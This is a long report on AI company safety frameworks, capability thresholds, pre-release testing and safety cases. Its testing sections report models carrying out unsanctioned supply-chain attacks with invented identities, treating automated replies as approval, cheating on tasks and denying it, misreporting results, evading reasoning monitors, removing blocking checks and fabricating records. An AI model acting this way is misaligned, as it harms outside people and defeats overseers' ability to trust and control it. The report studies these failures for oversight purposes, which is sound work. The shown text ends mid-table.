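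Anthropic has added two kinds of public document to hold itself to account. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for safety work, which Anthropic grades openly but doesn't treat as hard commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of these goals, which were to launch some ambitious research projects and to write an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards. Both steps are useful, but they are weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

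The other document, the Risk Report, comes out every three to six months. It describes what the models can do and the safeguards against the risks they pose, and assesses whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the automated R&D threshold. But Anthropic judges whether a model is past that threshold, so it can avoid a compulsory review by concluding that the model is below it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review whether or not one is required, and METR has reviewed part of one report.

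OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also kept discretion over their safeguards. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI never states how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind can accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches what other companies apply to similar models, even if their security is poor.

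### Thresholds that companies have declared reached

OpenAI made the clearest declaration. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its coming model, Astra. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had them, the first time it had put a model at this level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

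OpenAI was right to react in August, while it was still unsure. But its framework required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model, and almost 16 months after publishing that rule, it was apparently still working them out. Over the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, it defined stricter security requirements, paused a significant number of Astra workloads and let others continue once they met the new requirements. The framework doesn't define "further development", so it is unclear whether this counted as a halt. Safeguards should be written at the same time as the threshold, because by August the model already existed and every week of delay was costing OpenAI money.

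On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold of being able to fully automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was some of the work its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced that policy. The current R&D threshold refers to all of Anthropic's researchers, which is a far higher bar, though a separate threshold for sabotage covers some of the same danger.

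Anthropic also changed its upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In 2025, the threshold covered models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Since May 2026, it has covered models that could take the place of a leading specialist for a team with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but when a company changes a threshold while its models keep improving, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change is an improvement or just more convenient for the company.

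### Numbers or descriptions

Most of these thresholds are described in words, and experts could disagree about whether a model's help is "significant" or "meaningful". A numerical threshold is easier to check and harder for a developer to reinterpret when a release is worth billions. METR notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for measurable risk tiers.

Descriptions refer to the harm itself, while tests measure only something that tends to accompany it. Descriptions also last longer. In 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also worried that old tests would miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for similar reasons.

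OpenAI's latest proposal shows how hard it is to set a numerical limit on capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each limit. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning a cyberattack without getting closer to a limit. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures, but outsiders can't verify them.

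Even a well-chosen threshold needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Anthropic's threshold, for example, is a doubling of progress, and METR estimated the company's speed-up at 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic was just short of the threshold if the best estimate has to reach 2, but well past it if it is enough that 2 can't be ruled out. The choice between these rules matters more here than whether the threshold is 2 or 2.5.

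Whether the threshold is crossed also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares its progress with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much, which differs slightly from what METR measured. In July 2026 it also clarified that AI must raise the overall pace. If progress would have fallen by half without AI, and AI brought it back to the old rate, AI would have doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel out AI's contribution.

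Thresholds probably work best when they describe the danger in words and use a number to assign the burden of proof. Above that number, the company treats the threshold as reached unless a named person explains in writing why it hasn't been. OpenAI's use of "cannot rule out" in August worked roughly this way, but without a published number.

A plan that sets a numerical threshold also needs to state what happens when a model crosses it. METR names xAI as one of two companies that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

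### A worked commitment for automated AI R&D

Here is an invented commitment that tries to avoid these problems:

> Every three months, an outside evaluator estimates how fast the company's AI is improving. If the upper end of the 95% interval reaches twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI did much of its research, and AI plausibly accounts for most of the increase, then within 24 hours the chief safety officer stops AI systems from starting or changing training runs without a person's approval. She informs the board and the national AI security institute within 72 hours. The restriction ends when the board accepts a safety case that an outside reviewer has examined. If the officer fails to act, the chair of the board's safety committee does so within another 24 hours. If neither acts, the evaluator publishes its finding.

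The commitment uses a doubling because OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up would come very late. OpenAI estimates that a new generation of models would take about four weeks at that speed. If "several months" means three, the company would have built about three new generations before it could confirm that it had reached the threshold.

The restriction is also narrower than a halt. People could continue their research with AI help, but AI systems could no longer build their successors unsupervised. The company would give up less by complying, so it would be more likely to comply.

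The commitment has weaknesses. On METR's figures, it would have taken effect in October 2026, perhaps because of a wide interval rather than any real danger. Three months between measurements is a long time during an intelligence explosion. The approvals could also become a formality, since someone who approves 400 training runs a day isn't checking them. A company could guard against this by planting a few runs that should be rejected and counting how many the approvers catch.

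The three frameworks can be marked on the same five questions as any other part of a plan.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Critical) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Clear: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Clear: the company's leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Unclear: an unnamed "governance function" |
| On what sign? | Good: progress doubles, or AI can replace all researchers; no fixed method of measurement | Fair: fivefold speed-up for several months, or a "superhuman" research agent | Weak for acceleration, which has no figure; clearer for full automation |
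| With what power? | Can delay its models, but promises to do so only in certain competitive situations | Strong: halts further development | Partial: can block release and risky internal use, but need not stop development |
| By when? | Publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks; no deadline for safeguards | On reaching the threshold, but a speed-up takes months to confirm | Before release or risky internal use |
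| What if that fails? | Staff can report breaches; outsiders review some reports | A board committee oversees decisions | Aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |

Anthropic's framework has the most usable sign that a capability threshold has been crossed, and OpenAI's has the strongest consequence for crossing one, so a framework that combined them would be better than either. None of the three frameworks gives an outside body the power to act if the company doesn't.

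### How outside experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its Summer 2026 index, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to June 3 from public material and a voluntary survey of the companies. The final grades are averages of the experts' marks.

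| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

All nine companies got their lowest grade, or tied for their lowest, on existential safety. The best grade on the scorecard in this area is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute writes in its summary that no company exceeds C- in this area, which is true but understates how low the grades are.

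The reviewers' advice on frameworks matches the weaknesses above fairly closely. They want Anthropic to use quantitative thresholds and restore its promise to pause. They want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and clarify who has the authority to decide. They advise Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to start by publishing a full framework.

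Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it one step (0.3 points) higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. The reviewers also chose their own weights. The Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between Bs and Ds. Probably no reasonable weights would put Mistral above Anthropic, though.

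The method also rewards disclosure, so a company that does careful work but publishes little about it will score lower than one that publishes a good account of ordinary work. Some of the reviewers are outspoken critics of the industry. One, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Experts who think catastrophe unlikely might well have given higher marks, particularly on existential safety.

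The June cut-off came before both the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI's C+ for its safety framework is therefore based on evidence from two months before the company first had to apply its Critical level to a real model.

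## Testing models before release and before internal use

OpenAI was running Astra internally before it had worked out whether the model had Critical cyber abilities. A safety framework only works if someone finds out in time that a model has reached a threshold, so a company needs an evaluation programme that sets out what to test, when to test it, who does the testing and what follows from each result. Much of the best public evidence on such tests comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), partly because it has published its own mistakes.

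### What to test

Testers need to find out how much harm a model could do, how often it misbehaves without being asked to, and how well its safeguards hold up against people trying to bypass them.

Testers should measure a model's abilities with its safeguards off. If a model fails to break into a network while its filters are on, testers can't tell whether the task was too hard or the filters stopped it. Someone who stole the model could also remove the filters. Testers should study the model's behaviour in conditions as close to ordinary work as possible, because a model may act differently in an unusual situation. They should test the safeguards on the product that customers will get, with skilled people attacking it.

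A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. The testing company Gray Swan measured how easily attackers could hijack a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the probability of a successful hijack across 15 attacks as 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But an attacker who did hijack Argon might be able to do more damage than one who hijacked Nemotron, and only a test of the models' abilities could settle whether that is true.

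### When to test

Most outside testing happens shortly before release. AISI also tests models after release and has described testing at intervals throughout a system's life as a more sophisticated approach.

Companies may use a model for months before releasing it. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's directors warned the prime minister in a November 2026 letter that this was becoming more common and that companies might never release some of their strongest models. The timing of tests matters most for automated AI R&D, where much of the danger arises inside the company. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. OpenAI's staff had already been using it. If a company tests for this ability only when it prepares a release, its researchers may have been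 handing work to the model for months.

A better schedule starts during training, when testers run short tests that need few resources on saved copies of the model to catch a jump in ability. They run the full tests of ability and behaviour before anyone in the company uses the model for real work, and test the finished safeguards before release. After that, they repeat the relevant tests whenever the developer changes the model, its tools or its filters, because updates can make a model less safe. For example, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and it had to adjust which requests the models refuse.

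A reviewer can easily spot late testing if the company records when employees or AI agents first used the model for real work and when the full tests finished. If the work started before the tests finished, the company took a risk it had not yet fully measured.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

To find the most a model can do, testers have to give it what a determined attacker would, including good tools, plenty of time and many attempts. Researchers call this elicitation. If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, a single attempt will probably miss that ability, but an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

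Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range (a simulated network for hacking tests), imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off. The models began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

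GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at AISI's hardened cyber range. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier leading model for cyber work, failed every time.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the fastest run as 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run at five hours to save money, it would have recorded no successes in 12 attempts, even though the model could succeed every time. AISI regards even its actual results as a minimum, because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve them.

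The range was also easier than many real targets in some ways. It had no security staff watching for intruders, a Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test probably understates what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, but it doesn't show that the model could break into any well-defended company.

A model might also underperform deliberately. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly worse than its predecessor on some high-level biology tests, and thezvi worries that the drop might be deliberate, although a drop that small could easily be noise. One check is to train a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks. If its scores improve greatly, the model probably already had the ability.

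### Simulated chances to misbehave

Testing a model's behaviour is difficult because the model needs a realistic chance to do something harmful but must not be able to do any harm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used other language models to simulate everything that GPT-6 Astra interacted with. The testers asked Astra to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it attacked anything outside the exercise. They ran the test before Astra's release, with its cyber filters off.

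A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of test runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

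Astra often requested permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person answering "no" might well have stopped some of these attacks, so the 29.2% figure depends partly on how the testers worded the reply. The result is still worrying because companies want agents that can work without a person available to answer.

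Simulations are safe and easy to repeat, and testers can build them from past incidents, as AISI did here. But they are much less useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet, which AISI calls an urgent open problem.

### A trial with novices

Models can answer difficult biology questions, but a novice also needs practical skill to do dangerous laboratory work. Cyber ranges and simulations cannot show whether a model helps a novice do that work. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in 2026. Over the summer of 2025, 153 novices used either language models or only the internet while attempting laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus.

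In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the group without it. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the group without AI. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

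These results are some reassurance about the models of mid-2025, but they are compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. They also provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. A trial like this can show whether good scores on written tests carry over to the laboratory, but it takes months to run and analyse, during which a developer may release several new models. That is too slow for a company deciding whether to release a model next week.

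### Who runs the tests

Developers can test earliest and see the most, including a model's training data and its step-by-step reasoning. They also want to sell the model.

GPT-6 Astra shows why outside tests matter. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test, while Astra never did. In AISI's tests, Astra did worse than Sol. Both results could be correct because the tests were different, but someone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have thought the problem was solved. Socket criticises OpenAI for describing the unfavourable outside findings in its detailed safety document but leaving them out of the launch announcement.

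Contractors bring specialised skills that a developer may lack. For instance, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which the model must often find previously unknown flaws. But a contractor that depends on developers for its income may hesitate to publish unfavourable results, so its contract should let it publish without the developer's approval.

AI security institutes don't have that commercial interest, and they can draw on government security experts, as AISI did for Zero Energy. But they see only what companies let them see. AISI, for example, has no legal power to demand access (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

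A sensible division of work is for the developer to run every test and for outsiders to repeat the few that matter most to the decision. The outsiders need their own set-ups, because if they rerun the developer's test unchanged, they will miss whatever it missed.

### How many clean runs are enough

Some failures are dangerous even if they are rare, and a few hundred tests can easily miss them. Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion p of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is therefore:

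p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound, which is close to 3 divided by n for large n. The costs below assume $168 per run, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | About $2,000 |
| 122 | 2.4% | About $20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About $500,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | About $50 million |

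If customers give a model a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 2.4% would mean 24,000 failures a day, and even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean ten. To show that the rate is as low as 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 runs of one scenario without a failure. At 15.4 hours per run, with 1,000 running at a time, this would take more than six months.

The bound also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they catch 80% of them, 122 apparently clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

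In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, with the models' filters off and the live internet available. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

That average hides large differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. So Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none, but they shared only 44 runs. If each had about nine runs, the upper bound on any one model's rate of misbehavior is 28%, so AISI's data can't show that they behave better than Mythos 5.

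The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some prompts contained a mistake that led agents to treat the task as impossible to solve within the rules, which probably made misbehaviour more likely. The 8.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often these models would misbehave in these ways elsewhere, but the runs are strong evidence that they can.

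Testers can learn more from a limited number of runs by making failure more likely, as AISI's simulations did, but nobody knows how to convert the result into a rate for ordinary use. Developers can also study ordinary work at large scale. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks based on its staff's programming work, and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with Sol. If a particular failure had never occurred in 54,000 independent tasks, testers could be 95% confident that its rate on such tasks was below about 1 in 18,000. That limit might not hold in situations the tasks didn't include, and the worst failures probably require unusual situations.

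### Saturation, cheating and haste

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt. The range can now show that a new model is at least as good as Astra, but not how much better. METR's task horizon has the same limit. Few of METR's tasks take experts longer than a working day, and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, so the measure can't reliably distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 100-hour one.

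A perfect score can also mean that the answers were in the model's training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. Testers should start building a replacement test when the best models get about half the tasks right, since a good one can take months to build. Irregular's tests of real software can still measure improvement, because Astra left most of the medium and hard tasks unsolved.

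Cheating makes a score hard to interpret even when the tasks are difficult enough. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study of cyber tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if testers leave those tasks out. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol and gave three estimates of the model's task horizon instead of one. A company whose threshold lay between the highest and lowest estimates could choose the counting rule that gave the result it wanted, so it should set the rule before the test.

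Scores alone won't reveal cheating, so somebody has to read at least a sample of the transcripts. The blogger peralice nearly missed cheating in a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The automated grader had marked some runs as cheating, but the model's explanations sounded so honest that the grader seemed to be at fault. The model had actually misreported the numbers in its own code.

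Rushed testing can understate a model's abilities without anyone noticing, because a test that ends early looks much like one the model failed. Testers should therefore report the time and money allowed per attempt, the number of unfinished runs, and whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out. If scores were still rising, the result reflects the size of the budget as well as the model's ability.

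### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than usual. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), that each new generation of models detects tests more easily. Models notice artificial data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke them. A test environment that one generation did not detect may therefore not work on the next. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports similar findings for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

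Models that are aware of being tested can look less safe than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

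A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The study covers only six models from one company, and it matches tests to real situations only approximately.

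Claude Fable 5.2 may be a case of the more familiar worry. peralice took an environment that tempted models to cheat and added one line stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The result is tentative and comes from a couple of days' work. It also fits Hsu and Arnesen's explanation, because the line reveals what the benchmark measures.

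A model's awareness that it is being tested can push results either way, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. They also can't rely on a low misbehaviour score. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, against 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate could mean that it is honest, that it recognised the tests, or some of both.

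Testers can check in several ways whether a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. They can count how often the model mentions being tested, although it may notice without saying so. They can also add or remove a cue that suggests a test, as peralice did, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Comparing test results with records of real use is probably the most convincing check, but those records exist only once people are using the model. A company could therefore begin with a small, closely monitored internal trial, giving the model little access to company systems, before it allows wider use.

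OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. But monitoring is also getting harder. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let AISI's testers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected. Monitoring is therefore not a full replacement for tests that models have learned to recognise.

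### What a result should decide

AISI ran its simulations of GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, and OpenAI released it anyway. This may have been reasonable, because the filters that AISI switched off are designed to block attacks like those in the simulations, and OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. But OpenAI's framework has no threshold for a model that acts against its operators, so outsiders can't tell what rate would have been too high. A parliamentary inquiry found the same problem across the industry. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

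A company can avoid this by writing down the consequences of each result before anyone sees it. Here is an invented example.

| Stage | Test | Result that triggers action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Short ability tests every four weeks, safeguards off | Score passes the alert level | Only testers may use the model until they finish the full tests |
| Before internal use | Full ability tests; 300 simulated chances to exceed instructions | Any completed attack outside the permitted scope | No internet access or company passwords until the cause is fixed and 300 new simulations are clean |
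| Before release | Outsiders attack the finished safeguards for three weeks | They obtain dangerous help that the safeguards should block | Release waits for a repair and a new test |
| After an update | Repeat of the behaviour and safeguard tests | Clearly worse results than for the previous version | Users go back to the previous version within 24 hours |

Using 300 simulations is a compromise. If the model fails in none of them, its failure rate in simulations of this kind is probably below 1%, which is good enough for a closely watched internal trial but not for giving the model free use of the company's systems. The repeat tests should use new scenarios, because developers who train a model on the failures testers found may fix only those failures.

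The company should also decide beforehand what to do when a test produces no usable result. Testers may run out of time, or find that the model recognised most of the scenarios as tests. If the release date is fixed, managers will be tempted to treat the absence of a bad result as a pass. The earlier restrictions should stay in place until the testers have a result they can defend. An inconclusive test would then delay the company's own plans, which gives it a good reason to provide enough time and computing power for testing at the start.

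## Planning how a human-level system would be made safe, and arguing that it is

The easiest way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it is too weak to do serious harm. OpenAI can no longer make this argument about Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and developers that get close to AGI will probably become unable to make it about one danger after another. A developer that can't make this argument needs a technical plan covering how it will train the model to behave well, what the model could access if that training failed, how staff would notice the failure, and how quickly they could stop the model. The developer also has to judge whether the plan is enough, because a large risk can remain even after many precautions.

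### What a safety case contains

Developers increasingly want to make that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before frontier AI, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Safety cases also shift the burden of proof to developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

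A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be wrong, such as "For 90 days, our model can write code for 200 researchers with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious sabotage." The developer then divides this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and gives evidence for each, such as test results or records of use. The developer also needs to specify what would make the case lapse, such as a new version of the model or the discovery of a security flaw. Otherwise, a case written for one model could end up covering a much stronger successor.

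Anthropic published some sketches of safety cases in 2024. It thinks a mathematical proof that an AI system will be safe in the real world is probably infeasible, and instead wants a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A full safety case could run to hundreds of pages, making a weak premise easy to miss.

Anthropic has since written a case for a model in use. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman says his team identified nine pathways to harm and wrote a couple of pages on each, arguing from the evidence that the risk was low. The team had practised on imaginary future models, but for a real deployment it had to deal with practical constraints, including the details of the company's security infrastructure. A case built this way can still miss pathways that nobody thought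 of.

### Three kinds of argument

A developer that argues from inability claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. This is the easiest argument to support, since it needs only good tests of the model's abilities. It may also hold for some dangers after it has failed for others. For example, a model that can break into company networks might still be unable to help design a new biological weapon.

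Once a model is capable enough to do harm, the developer can argue that its safeguards are adequate. Testers assume the worst case, which for misalignment is a model trying to cause harm, and check whether monitors, access limits and human approval would stop it. A big advantage of this approach is that the developer doesn't have to know the model's goals. But people or weaker models usually have to play the hostile model in these tests, and they may miss strategies that the real one would use.

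The most ambitious argument is that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it wouldn't try to do harm even though it could and might get away with it. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for this if the model recognises the tests. Ordinary use can also reveal failures that no test was designed to find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered, so the company paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

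According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding.

In practice, developers combine these arguments. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level controls. This makes sense, because an isolated model can't do much useful work. But it leaves OpenAI depending most on the model's trustworthiness, which is the hardest property to demonstrate, when the model can do the most damage.

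### OpenAI's proposal for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexities that are hard to predict.

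The proposed documents cover alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the developer fixes training tasks that a model could cheat on and tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested. For containment, the developer attacks its own isolated environments to find weaknesses and keeps records that nobody can alter. For monitoring, it sets a deadline for responding to urgent alerts, and the training run pauses automatically if nobody meets it.

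The procedure for approving a case is more unusual. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account of the guidelines, reports that a different member of the team looks for weaknesses in the case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. The company must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

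The dissent report is probably the best idea here, since people who have spent months on a training run are badly placed to find reasons to stop it. The individual vetoes help too, because a majority can't outvote one worried scientist. But everyone with a veto works for the company, which could lose a great deal of money if one is used. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

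*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by early November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. About six weeks earlier, it had called such cases an aspiration. OpenAI may have made fast progress, or it may be approving documents that fall well short of the standard it described in September. Outsiders would need to read some of the cases to tell.

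### A safety case for one use

Here is an invented case for a model, M, that is strong enough to sabotage its developer's research.

| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | For 90 days, M can write and run code for 200 researchers, without internet access, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious sabotage |
| First step | The chance that M attempts serious sabotage is at most 5% |
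| Evidence | Its training didn't reward subversion; strong tests didn't provoke any; records of a small earlier trial contain no attempts |
| Second step | If M makes an attempt, the monitors miss it at most 10% of the time |
| Evidence | The monitors missed 15 of 300 planted attempts, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 8% |
| Third step | If the monitors miss an attempt, it causes serious damage at most 10% of the time |
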